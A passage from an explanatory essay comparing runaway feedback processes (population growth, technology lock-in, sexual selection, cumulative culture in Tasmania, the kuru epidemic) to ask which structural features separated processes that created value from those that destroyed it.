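# What distinguishes runaway processes that created value from those that destroyed it

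## What is a runaway process, and how is its value judged?

A runaway process is one that feeds on its own growth, strongly enough and for long enough to change its surroundings greatly. Infections cause more infections. People who can read teach others to read. Rising house prices attract buyers, whose bids push prices up again. Some runaway processes have made people far healthier or richer and others have ruined them, although their early growth often looked much the same. Historians, ecologists, epidemiologists and economists have mostly studied their own cases separately. Comparing these cases could show whether a few structural features, such as whether the people a process harms can slow it, went with good or bad outcomes, and whether anyone could have seen those features in time. The question is more pressing now that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which is a loop of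 the same general form.

### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

A feedback loop exists wherever the amount of something affects how fast that amount changes. Meadows's introductory book *Thinking in Systems* divides these loops into reinforcing and balancing ones. In reinforcing feedback, more of something causes still more of it. Interest on a savings account adds to the balance, so the account earns more interest the next year. In balancing feedback, more of something causes forces that reduce it. A cup of coffee loses heat faster the hotter it is compared with the room, so its cooling slows as it approaches room temperature.

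Engineers call reinforcing feedback positive and balancing feedback negative, but neither kind is good or bad in itself. Reinforcing feedback can make things steadily worse. When soil washes away, fewer plants grow, fewer roots hold the soil, and more of it washes away. Balancing feedback can hold people in a bad state. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, recalls an old argument among economists that raising the incomes of the poor was useless, because the poor would have more children and sink back to their former standard of living. The argument is dubious, but it describes a balancing loop that would keep people poor. In SERC's *Fostering Feedback Loop Thinking*, a set of teaching materials, students sort twelve short stories in which loops of either kind lead to desirable or undesirable results.

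Most quantities are affected by several feedback loops at once, and their behaviour depends on which loop is stronger. Meadows gives the example of the world population in 2007, when there were about 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. Births form the reinforcing loop and deaths the balancing one. A lasting surplus of 12 births per 1,000 people would more than double the population within sixty years, but with the same births and 30 deaths per 1,000, the population would shrink. A runaway process is one whose reinforcing feedback outweighs its balancing feedback for long enough to change its surroundings greatly. How much change counts as "greatly" is a matter of judgement, but hardly anyone would call a savings account at 2 percent interest a runaway process, even though it grows by reinforcing feedback.

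Reinforcing feedback also lets a small cause have a large effect. In one of Maruyama's examples, water collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water, until a tree can root in it. In another, a farmer happens to settle at one spot on a uniform plain. Others follow, one opens a tool shop, a food stand appears next to it, and eventually the settlement becomes a city. A historian who searched the original plain for the reason the city grew at that spot would find none. If Maruyama is right, the starting conditions may be of little help in predicting where a runaway process will begin, and studying the loop is a better way to predict its course.

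### The arithmetic of growth

Two numbers describe how fast a reinforcing loop grows. The gain is how much one unit produces in the next round, and the generation time is how long a round takes. For an infection, the gain is the number of people one infected person infects (epidemiologists call it the reproduction number), and the generation time is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. In a savings account that pays 7 percent a year, each dollar becomes $1.07 after a year, so the gain is 1.07 and the generation time is one year.

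If the gain stays the same, the size after *n* rounds is the starting size times the gain to the power *n*:

N(n) = N(0) × gⁿ

Here N(0) is the starting size and g is the gain. A process grows if its gain is above 1 and dies out if its gain is below 1.

With a gain of 2 and a generation time of five days, a single infection on the first day leads to 1,024 new infections in the tenth round, after fifty days, because each infection causes two more and 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. The arithmetic would be the same for people who had just learned to read if each taught two others within five days.

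Modest changes in the gain or the generation time have large effects after several rounds. With a gain of 1.5, ten rounds turn 1 into about 58. With a gain of 2 and a generation time of two and a half days, 1 becomes 1,048,576 after twenty rounds, which take fifty days. With a gain of 0.5, ten rounds reduce a thousand cases to about one. For slower growth, Meadows divides 70 by the yearly growth in percent to get the rough doubling time in years, so money doubles in about ten years at 7 percent and fourteen at 5 percent.

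A process can keep growing after its gain falls below 1. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. The population will still grow for a while, because a human generation takes decades and many people now alive have yet to have children.

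### Three shapes of growth

Growth with a constant gain is exponential: the quantity doubles again and again in the same length of time. Growth can be faster than exponential if a larger size raises the gain or shortens the generation time. In the simplest case the growth rate rises in proportion to the size, and the quantity follows a hyperbola,

N(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a fixed date. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many doublings would fit in before T. S-shaped growth, by contrast, starts out exponentially and levels off, because the gain falls towards 1 as the quantity nears a ceiling.

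The table compares invented processes that all start at 1. The exponential one has a gain of 2 every five days. The S-shaped one starts with almost the same gain, which then shrinks in step with the room left under a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic one takes 25 days to double for the first time, and its date T is day 50.

| Day | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
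| 25 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| 40 | 256 | 226 | 5 |
| 45 | 512 | 401 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 641 | no finite value |
| 65 | 8,192 | 1,000 | – |

For the first 25 days, nobody could tell the exponential process from the S-shaped one by counting. The hyperbolic process looks the least alarming for nearly the whole period and overtakes the exponential one just over an hour before day 50.

No real quantity reaches infinity, but a hyperbola can fit real data for a long time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to nearly two thousand years of estimates of the human population. They assumed that people communicate and cooperate, and so raise their own rate of growth as their numbers rise. Their curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von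 Foerster's birthday and the calculation carried an error of five and a half years either way. The fit was serious, though, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeats the exercise with data up to 2023 and finds exponential growth at first, so slow that the population took roughly 2,100 years to double, then a gradual acceleration, and from about 1700 a hyperbolic stretch that would reach infinity in 2030.

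### Why every process meets a limit

The population stopped following the curve, but not because food or land had run out. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had left out the possibility of people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, disagrees that this was an oversight. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, reads it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed trend is a hopeless guide to a system that regulates itself, and as a plea for people to limit their numbers before the planet's limits forced them to. On either reading, the curve had fit well for two thousand years, and nothing in that fit showed that a balancing loop was about to take over.

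Meadows explains why some balancing loop always ends up limiting growth. Anything physical that grows draws on its surroundings for energy, materials or room, and the surroundings are finite. A virus runs out of people who can still catch it, and a popular new product runs out of customers. The balancing loops exist from the start, but they are too weak to notice while the quantity is small. Ideas also face limits, because even though copying an idea uses up nothing, people need time and attention to learn and apply it.

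A distant limit delays the end of exponential growth less than one might expect. Meadows models an oil field that holds enough for 200 years at the initial rate of pumping. If the company expands its equipment by 5 percent a year, extraction peaks after about 40 years. A field twice as large delays the peak by only about 14 years, which is one doubling time at 5 percent. Soon after the peak, the company can no longer pay for its equipment and shuts down, leaving the oil that is most expensive to extract in the ground.

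Balancing feedback also acts late, because people who learn of a problem can change only what happens next. Reacting faster can make the problem worse. In another of Meadows's models, a car dealer who tries to correct gaps in stock within two days instead of three gets much larger swings in the number of cars on the lot, because deliveries from the factory are still delayed. Spreading the correction over six days reduces the swings.

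### Judging the value of a process

The growth equation has no term for value. The same calculation produces the 1,024 infections and the 1,024 new readers. Meadows writes that exponential growth is good or bad news "depending on what is growing".

The teaching blog *System Dynamics* argues instead that a better outcome requires changing the loop's direction, not replacing the loop, and uses two American cities as its example. In Austin, engineers attracted companies and companies attracted engineers, and the population more than tripled between 1980 and 2020. In Detroit, the same loop ran backwards after factories closed: workers left, the tax base shrank, services got worse, and more people left. Judging a loop by its direction works for cities, where growth is usually welcome, but it does not distinguish infections from reading. Both grow, and the difference lies in what the growth does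 to people.

Even when we know what is growing, our judgment of whether the process created or destroyed value depends on whose gains and losses we count, over what period, and compared with what alternative. Each of these choices can reverse the judgment, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a dry valley has 100 households, each growing 10 sacks of grain a year. One household builds a deep well with a pump, profits from it, and lends its neighbours the money to do the same. They lend in turn, and soon 60 households have pumps and harvest 16 sacks each. But the pumps lower the water table, so the shallow wells of the other 40 households run dry and their harvests fall to 6 sacks each.

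The valley as a whole now grows 1,200 sacks a year instead of 1,000, but the pumps are a disaster for the 40 households without them. Adding up the sacks doesn't settle whether the pumps created value, because the sum treats a sack as worth the same to a household with 16 as to one with 6. *Evolution, Complex Systems and the Dialectic* (Knapp, 1999) gives a reason to expect such splits, which is that reinforcing feedback often widens inequality, especially when the growing thing is control over something scarce, such as land or money. In the board game Monopoly, for example, property brings in rent, rent buys more property, and the game ends when all players but one have lost everything. The argument applies less to reading, because one person's learning to read leaves no less for others to learn.

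The result for the whole valley also depends on how long we count. In ten years the pumps bring in 2,000 extra sacks. If the deep water then gives out as well and every household drops to 7 sacks a year, the valley produces 300 fewer sacks a year than before the first pump. The accumulated gain is gone before the end of year 17, and after 25 years the valley is 2,500 sacks behind. In practice, the choice of period and the choice of people often go together. In Meadows's oil field, an owner who wants money quickly has reason to prefer fast growth, while a worker who wants a lasting job and a stable town would prefer slow growth.

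The alternative matters even if one stops at ten years and counts everybody. The pumps look good compared with the valley as it was. But if the households could have dug a shared canal for the same money and harvested 13 sacks each, the valley would have grown 1,300 sacks a year, 100 more than with the pumps. If instead a drought was coming that would have cut every household to 5 sacks without pumps, and the 40 households could buy just enough water from their neighbours to keep their 6, then even those 40 are better off with the pumps.

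The alternative is the hardest of these choices to defend in real cases, because nobody can observe it. Historians can find records of harvests and deaths, but not of the effects of a canal that was never dug. Two historians may agree on every recorded fact about a process but disagree about whether it did good because they disagree about what would have happened instead.

### Five historical families

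Five kinds of runaway process have left enough evidence to compare them. In accumulating culture, people learn skills and knowledge from others and add to them, so that later learners start with more. In farming and industry, output supports more people and equipment, which produce more output. In species invasions, organisms that people have carried to a new region breed and spread there. In epidemics, each infected host can infect others. In financial bubbles, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices higher still.

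## Why can a process spread while making people worse off?

A process spreads when its gain is above 1, and benefits to people raise the gain only if they affect whether the process continues. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2023) applies a similar idea to human history. It diagrams the reinforcing loops that scholars have proposed behind fire use, farming, complex states and industry, and argues that faster-spreading systems tended to displace slower ones. For instance, groups that cooked could eat more kinds of food, so they grew more numerous and moved into the land of groups that did not. Early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did, but farming still spread because farmland could feed more people per square kilometre.

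A system that spreads quickly may not last. According to Lenton and Scheffer, the largest agrarian empires tended to be short-lived because their elites fought over shrinking resources until civil war broke out. They see a similar problem in modern industrial growth, which spreads quickly while damaging the climate and ecosystems it depends on. They want societies to aim for persistence instead of growth.

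A practice can also persist for a long time while doing harm. Foot-binding lasted about a thousand years in China before people abandoned it within one generation, which Lenton and Scheffer cite as a hopeful example of how quickly attitudes can change. Their diagrams organise existing hypotheses without testing them, so they show only how such loops could have worked. Four mechanisms explain in more detail how a process can grow while doing harm.

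### Costs that fall on outsiders

People usually expand an activity when it pays them, and they can ignore the costs to others, which economists call externalities. Suppose a dye works earns its owner 5 a year after expenses, while its waste costs the fishermen downstream 8 a year in lost catch. The owner saves the profit and builds another dye works. Once there are twenty on the river, the owners gain 100 a year and the fishermen lose 160. If a court made the owners pay for the lost fish, each dye works would lose 3 a year and nobody would build more.

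Let b be what a participant gains, c what the participant gives up, and e what everyone else loses as a result. The process spreads if b is greater than c, and it destroys value if b is less than c + e. Both happen when b is between c and c + e.

The outsiders may live far away or not yet be born. A course of antibiotics helps the patient, but it also favours bacteria that the drug cannot kill, which may infect strangers years later. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2024) lists antibiotic resistance as an evolutionary trap, noting that resistance spreads between countries, poor monitoring delays the response, and health systems now rely on the drugs. Other outsiders are easy to see but have no power. Lenton and Scheffer describe a reinforcing cycle in which western European nations grew richer by taking slaves, cotton, sugar and tobacco from poorer ones. The enslaved people suffered most and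 had no say in whether the trade continued.

### Arms races

In an arms race, the participants themselves lose. Suppose two neighbouring states each have an income of 10. Arming costs 3, and a state that arms alone can seize 5 from its neighbour. If neither arms, both keep 10. If only one arms, it ends up with 12 and its neighbour with 5. If both arm, neither can seize anything and both are left with 7. Each state does better by arming whatever the other does, since it gets 12 instead of 10 if the other doesn't arm, and 7 instead of 5 if the other does. So both arm, and both are poorer than if neither had. They face the same choice again when a new weapon becomes available.

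Lenton and Scheffer describe a long arms race of this kind on the edge of the Eurasian steppe. Nomads on horseback extorted goods from farming states, the states built armies in response, and each side's military inventions pushed the other to invent more. The farming states became larger and more complex as a result. An arms race can therefore produce useful things, such as better administration, but whether they outweighed the harm depends on what the states would have done otherwise.

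Animals can get into arms races too. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, model males that fight over females and judge a rival by the size of its weapons, such as horns or claws. A male becomes more aggressive towards a rival with smaller weapons and more cautious towards one with larger weapons. In simplified notation, weapons run away if

h × d × t > c

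where h is how reliably larger weapons go with larger bodies, d is how strongly males adjust their aggression to the difference in weapons, t is how much more harm an aggressive opponent does for being larger, and c is how strongly natural selection acts against oversized weapons. In one of their simulations d is 0.4, t is 0.2 and c is 0.05. With h at 0.4, the left side comes to 0.032, and weapons settle at a stable size. With h at 0.8 it comes to 0.064, and weapons and bodies keep growing together. Aggression levels off in both cases, because its benefit stays the same while its cost rises.

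### Runaway sexual selection

The biologist Ronald Fisher described a different kind of runaway process in 1930, in a passage that Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* reprints. If females come to prefer males with slightly longer tails, perhaps because those males are healthier, their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the long tail and the preference. As more females prefer long tails, a long tail brings a male more mates, even after it is too long to help him survive. Females who choose such males then have sons who attract more mates, so the preference spreads along with the tail. Fisher expected both to advance "with ever increasing speed" until the harm to males' survival outweighed their advantage in mating.

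UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* gives a numerical example in which some females are choosy and mate only with ornamented males, while the rest mate at random. If half of the females are choosy and half of the males are ornamented, ornamented males get three quarters of the matings and average three times as many offspring as plain males. Two thirds of the ornamented males' mates are choosy, compared with half of all females, so the genes for the ornament and for the preference increasingly end up in the same offspring.

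This explains why the ornament and the preference spread together, but not why they would speed up. According to Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, models with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference cannot produce a runaway. Russell Lande was the first to produce one mathematically, in a 1981 model in which many genes affect each trait:

Δz = ½ G β

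Δy = ½ B β

Here Δz is the change in average tail length in one generation, and Δy is the change in the average length that females prefer. G measures the inherited variation in tail length, and B measures how strongly inherited tail length and inherited preference vary together. The net pressure on tails, β, is the mating advantage of a longer tail minus the harm it does to survival. The factor of one half appears because this pressure acts only on males. In this model the preference neither helps nor harms the females who have it, so it changes only through its inherited link to tail length, B.

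Dividing one equation by the other shows that each extra centimetre of average tail shifts the preferred length by B/G centimetres. A stronger preference raises the mating advantage of long tails, while longer tails cost more in survival. The runaway occurs if the advantage rises faster than the cost, which Moore and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

(B/G) × s > c

where s is the strength of sexual selection and c the strength of natural selection. With invented values of 0.4 for s and 0.1 for c, a B/G of 0.2 gives 0.08 on the left, so tails settle at a stable length. A B/G of 0.3 gives 0.12, and each centimetre makes the next one more advantageous.

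Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values. A runaway is also harder when females lose time or offspring by being choosy. Selection then acts directly on the preference, and in some models both the preference and the exaggerated ornament disappear. But Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) found in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected* that a runaway is still possible if choosy females are likely enough to mate with ornamented males.

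The females' preference determines which tails help males mate, but that preference changes along with the tails. Mating success therefore stops being evidence that a long tail is good for anything else. Something similar could happen wherever people judge a product by standards they learned from it.

### Lock-in by increasing returns

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. EH.net's *Path dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway when connecting lines use it too. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that people choosing between such technologies can get stuck with the worse one.

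In one of Arthur's examples, technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. The table completes the example with payoffs that rise by 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A and by 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
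| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A. The second can get 10.1 from A or 4 from B, and also chooses A. After a hundred people have chosen A, the next person can get 20 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody uses B. If the hundred had all chosen B, the next person could get 34 from it.

Chance can also settle the outcome. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the argument, Arthur supposes that half of the adopters naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each gets a benefit of 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Once one technology is ahead by three, even adopters who prefer the other one choose it, so its lead can only grow. Arthur compares this to drivers on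 an island who have not agreed on a side of the road. A dog running into the road might determine which side they all end up using. Lock-in does no harm in that case, because drivers only need to all use the same side.

Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that harmful lock-in requires very restrictive conditions. If everyone knows the payoffs, expects many adopters and will benefit from those who come later, they will all choose B from the start. If only a few people know the payoffs, they can profit from the mistake. For example, an owner of B could pay the first twenty adopters a total of about 63 to make up for what they would lose by not choosing A. B would then attract people without help, and the owner could recover the money from later users. If nobody could have known that B was better, Liebowitz and Margolis consider the outcome regrettable but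 not a market failure.

They also dispute a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of the VHS video format over Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but buyers preferred VHS, which outsold Betamax within months of its arrival. The picture quality was similar, but VHS tapes could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax tapes.

The objection is strongest where somebody owns the better technology and can see its promise. Arthur's 1983 model excludes patents and assumes that anyone may use either technology, so nobody has a reason to subsidise the better one. Customs and shared standards often fit that assumption. Arthur's 1989 paper adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. People stuck with an unforeseeable mistake lose just as much even if it is not a market failure.

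### Seven features to test

In each of these mechanisms, the process keeps growing because nothing corrects the harm in time. Asking what could have corrected it leads to seven features that might separate good outcomes from bad ones.

Cost feedback is the ability of those who bear a process's costs to slow or stop it. The fishermen lacked this ability until the court intervened. Those who bear the costs do not always have it: the two armed states both pay for their armies, but neither can safely disarm alone.

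The runaway growth of tails through mate choice suggests that such processes need an independent test in each round to discard bad results before the next round builds on them. Survival is such a test for tails, but a weak test may be no better than none, since long tails still spread if their mating advantage outweighs the extra deaths they cause.

People can avoid lock-in more easily if they learn which technology is better while few have adopted either. Early visibility, which means that people can see harm before the process has spread, helps only if they also have time to act. That depends on the speed margin, which is the generation time compared with the response time. With a gain of 2 and a generation time of five days, people who take thirty days to respond face a process 64 times as large as when the harm began. If they respond in five days, it has only doubled. Waiting for harmful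 systems to die out takes far longer. According to Lenton and Scheffer, some societies replace others through extinction on a timescale of about 500 years.

Coupling follows less directly from the four mechanisms. It means ties, such as debt, that spread a failure in one place to others, so the collapse of a process also harms people who never joined it. But ties can also soften a loss, as when a region with a good harvest sends food to one with a poor harvest.

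Lock-in most directly affects reversibility, or whether people can undo the process once they find it harmful. After a hundred people have adopted A, anyone who switches to B alone sees their payoff drop from 20 to 4. Lock-in can also hold good choices in place, so low reversibility should make harm last longer without making it more likely to begin.

Processes differ in whether they need the people they affect to be healthy, skilled and willing. Lenton and Scheffer describe how industrial technology eventually made schooling more valuable, which led parents to have fewer children and educate them better, and those children then sped up technological progress. This kind of growth gives those who profit from it a reason to invest in people. A need for labour alone is not enough, since slave owners needed workers and used force to get them.

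All seven are hypotheses, and they overlap. Anyone who already knows how a case ended may be tempted to judge its features to fit the outcome, so a fair test has to rely on what people could have known at the time.

| Feature | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost feedback | Processes do less harm where those who bear the costs can stop them | Victims had that power and used it, but the harm was just as great |
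| Outside check | Bad results accumulate more slowly where independent tests are strong | Bad results build up equally fast with and without such tests |
| Early visibility | People prevent more harm if they can see it while the process is small | Early warnings make no difference even where people are able to act |
| Speed margin | Harm is smaller where people can respond within one round | Fast and slow processes do equal damage when the other features are similar |
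| Coupling | The same initial failure does more damage where ties are strong | Damage stays local despite strong ties, or spreads just as far without them |
| Reversibility | Harm ends sooner where people can undo the process | Harm lasts equally long whether or not people can undo the process |
| Dependence on people | Growth tends to leave people healthier and more skilled | A process needs healthy, skilled and willing people but leaves them worse off for generations |

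## Why did accumulating culture mostly widen what people could do?

Accumulating culture, usually called cumulative culture, can produce skills that no one person could invent. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of bone-tipped arrows from Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of those tools had no other use, and small errors in straightening the wood or fixing the feathers made the arrow perform much worse.

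People without such inherited skills can starve in places where others live well. Henrich (2023) describes 27 experienced frontiersmen who set off towards the Pacific and soon could not find food. When their fishhook broke, they caught no fish, and they failed to make working spears, hooks, weirs or canoes.

### How imperfect copying can improve a skill

A copy is usually worse than the original, so it isn't obvious why skills should improve at all. In Henrich's 2004 model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill changes in each generation by

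Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the best person's skill, and β is how widely the copies vary. The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best teacher, which grows with N because the best of many copies tends to be better than the best of a few. Variation also helps, because if everyone makes the same mistake, there is no better version to copy.

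The gain rises only with the logarithm of N, the number of learners. Each doubling adds about 0.69β, so going from 100 learners to 200 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* compares a simple skill, with α at 7, and a complex one, with α at 9. In both cases β is 1. The equation gives these changes per generation:

| Learners | Simple skill | Complex skill |
|---|---|---|
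| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |

If a population of 5,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, the simple skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the complex skill starts to decay. Setting Δz to zero gives the number of learners at which a skill neither improves nor decays:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

That is about 616 learners for the simple skill and 4,550 for the complex one.

With a fixed number of learners, skill rises by the same amount each generation, which is not yet a runaway process. It becomes one if better skills feed more people and so increase the number of learners. Mesoudi suggests that a skill becomes harder to copy as it becomes more complex, so α should rise with the skill, creating a balancing loop. With β at 1, improvement would stop once α reached about 9.1 for 5,000 learners, or 7.5 for 1,000.

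### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed fishing spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time. But stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

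Henrich estimates that the 4,000 Tasmanians alive when Europeans arrived included 800 to 1,000 learners of any one skill, after leaving out children, the old, and whichever sex did not practise it. He argues that this isolated population was too small to keep its hardest skills. He rejects the idea that the harsh climate explains the loss, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or colder climate and had bows, nets, sewn clothing and fishing lines. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

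*Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read 2006) argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. People may stop making a tool because they have changed how they get food, even when there are enough experts to copy. If so, a smaller toolkit is not evidence that anyone was worse off.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of the supposed losses. Bone points, they write, are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. The other missing tools may never have existed on the island. It is even uncertain whether earlier Tasmanians fished, because some of the fish bones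 may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn the way Henrich's model assumes. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where everyone copies only a parent, population size does not affect skill. Henrich had anticipated this by letting some learners copy a parent while the rest copy the best person, which slows the change without moving the threshold. But his equation for this mixture implies that copying a parent causes no average loss of skill, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses he assumes for those who copy the best person.

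Comparisons across societies give the hypothesis little support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, while four linked complexity only to how risky the environment was. The two positive studies covered societies that produced food, unlike the Tasmanians, and neither accounted for specialisation. A large village can support a full-time blacksmith, who becomes skilled through practice rather than by having more people to copy. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for Henrich's model, although the mechanism could still work elsewhere.

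### Tests in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test whether the mechanism works. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reviews early experiments in which groups of four built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay while newcomers gradually replaced the old members. The towers got taller, even though no builder stayed throughout.

Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Over 15 rounds, players could make a simple arrowhead or a complex fishing net. Larger groups were better at keeping and improving both skills.

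*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had actually done worse. It argued that fewer large groups should have given up the net, given how many of their members could have kept making it. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player alone would have an 80 percent chance of making the arrowhead in the last round. If players choose independently, the chance that nobody in a group of four makes a net is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The table compares the results with this calculation.

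| Players in each group | Number of groups | Groups with no net in the last round | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The results are close to what chance would produce if group size had no effect on individual players. Players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Large groups seem to have kept the net mainly because one person is enough to preserve a skill, and they had more people who might.

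*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) varied the number of teachers each learner had. In the first experiment, beginners learned to use an image editor from either one or five members of the previous laboratory generation. After ten generations, skill had improved greatly among those with five teachers but not at all among those with one. The second experiment began with trained experts in tying knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but more slowly with five teachers. The slower decline supports the idea that a choice of teachers protects difficult skills, though five teachers may not be enough to maintain them.

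Copying is also easier when learners can see the whole process. In one experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players who saw exactly how others had made an item reproduced it easily, while those with partial information had to guess the missing steps. In the terms of Henrich's model, partial information raises α.

Learning from others has drawbacks that a comparison of large and small groups can hide. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) describes an experiment that assigned 570 people to work alone, in chains of four generations, or in groups of two or four. Each newcomer to a chain has to spend time relearning what the last person knew, and members of a group may waste time by working on the same idea. Someone working alone avoids both problems, so a fair test compares a chain with one person who gets as much practice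 as all its members combined.

### Why useful skills outlasted useless ones

In Henrich's model, skills can improve because learners can tell who is best. If they chose a teacher at random, a large population would not help, because they would do no better on average than if they had only one person to copy. When N is 1, the equation gives a loss of 6.4 per generation even for the simple skill.

People can usually judge a tool by its results. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants moved weights along a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a ramp faster. They worked in 14 chains of five people, and each person had five tries. Derex and colleagues explain that everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two settings and scores. The wheels got faster along the chains,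 but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. They only needed to see the scores, keep the good settings and drop the bad ones.

Each use of a fishhook is a similar test. Whether it catches fish doesn't depend on the maker's reputation or on how many neighbours use the same design, so the outside check is independent of what people already believe. Someone whose hook fails finds out the same day, bears the loss and can switch to another design without asking anyone. The outside check, early visibility and cost feedback are all strong here, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

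This test covers only what a tool does for its user. A better spear passes it whether the user hunts seals or attacks neighbours. Culture can therefore widen what people are able to do while making some of them worse off, and the gains and losses from farming and industrial technology were often spread very unevenly.

### Kuru: harm with a hidden cause

In the twentieth century, a funeral custom among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea caused an epidemic of kuru, a fatal brain disease. When someone died, relatives ate the body, partly to help free the dead person's spirit. *The epidemiology of kuru* (Alpers, 2008) reports about 1,000 deaths from 1957 to 1961 in a region of some 40,000 people. Women and young children ate the whole body, while men rarely took part and never ate the brain. In the first three years of research, 60 percent of the victims were women and 2 percent were men. *Kuru,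 the First Human Prion Disease* reports a death rate of about 35 per 1,000 in some villages and a ratio of 1.67 males to every female among the South Fore.

The custom had not always been deadly, and many communities elsewhere practised it without harm. According to Alpers, the epidemic probably began when one person spontaneously developed an infectious protein, or prion, in the brain, and relatives ate the body. A similar disease arises in about one person per million each year. At that rate, the kuru region would have one such case about every 25 years, and not every case would necessarily start an epidemic, so people could follow the custom for generations without discovering the risk.

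Once the kuru epidemic had started, people could see the deaths but not their cause. Symptoms appeared about 12 years after infection on average, sometimes after only 2 years and sometimes after more than 50. Even the scientists who arrived in 1957 at first favoured a genetic explanation. They injected chimpanzees with tissue from victims, waited about two years for the animals to fall ill, and had worked out the connection with funerals by 1967. Kuru spread slowly for an epidemic, which gave people more time to respond, but the long delay before symptoms also hid the cause.

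The custom ended for other reasons when Australian officials banned it in the 1950s, as one of their first acts of control over the area. *The changing face of kuru* (Mathews, 2008) concludes that most transmission had stopped by 1957 and that research played almost no part in ending the epidemic. Nobody understood the danger of the practice when it was banned, and the officials could have used the same power over the Fore to stop a harmless or useful custom.

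The custom was easier to reverse than the harm it had done. Public feasts stopped by the mid-1950s, and people had given up the practice altogether by the early 1960s, but those already infected went on dying for decades. Alpers records a death as late as 2005.

### Foot-binding: harm that everyone could see

The harm of foot-binding was plain from the start. Mothers whose own feet had been bound did the same to their young daughters, who had no say. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that the custom survived as a convention of the marriage market. It began among the elite, spread as families tried to marry their daughters into higher ranks, and became a condition of a respectable marriage.

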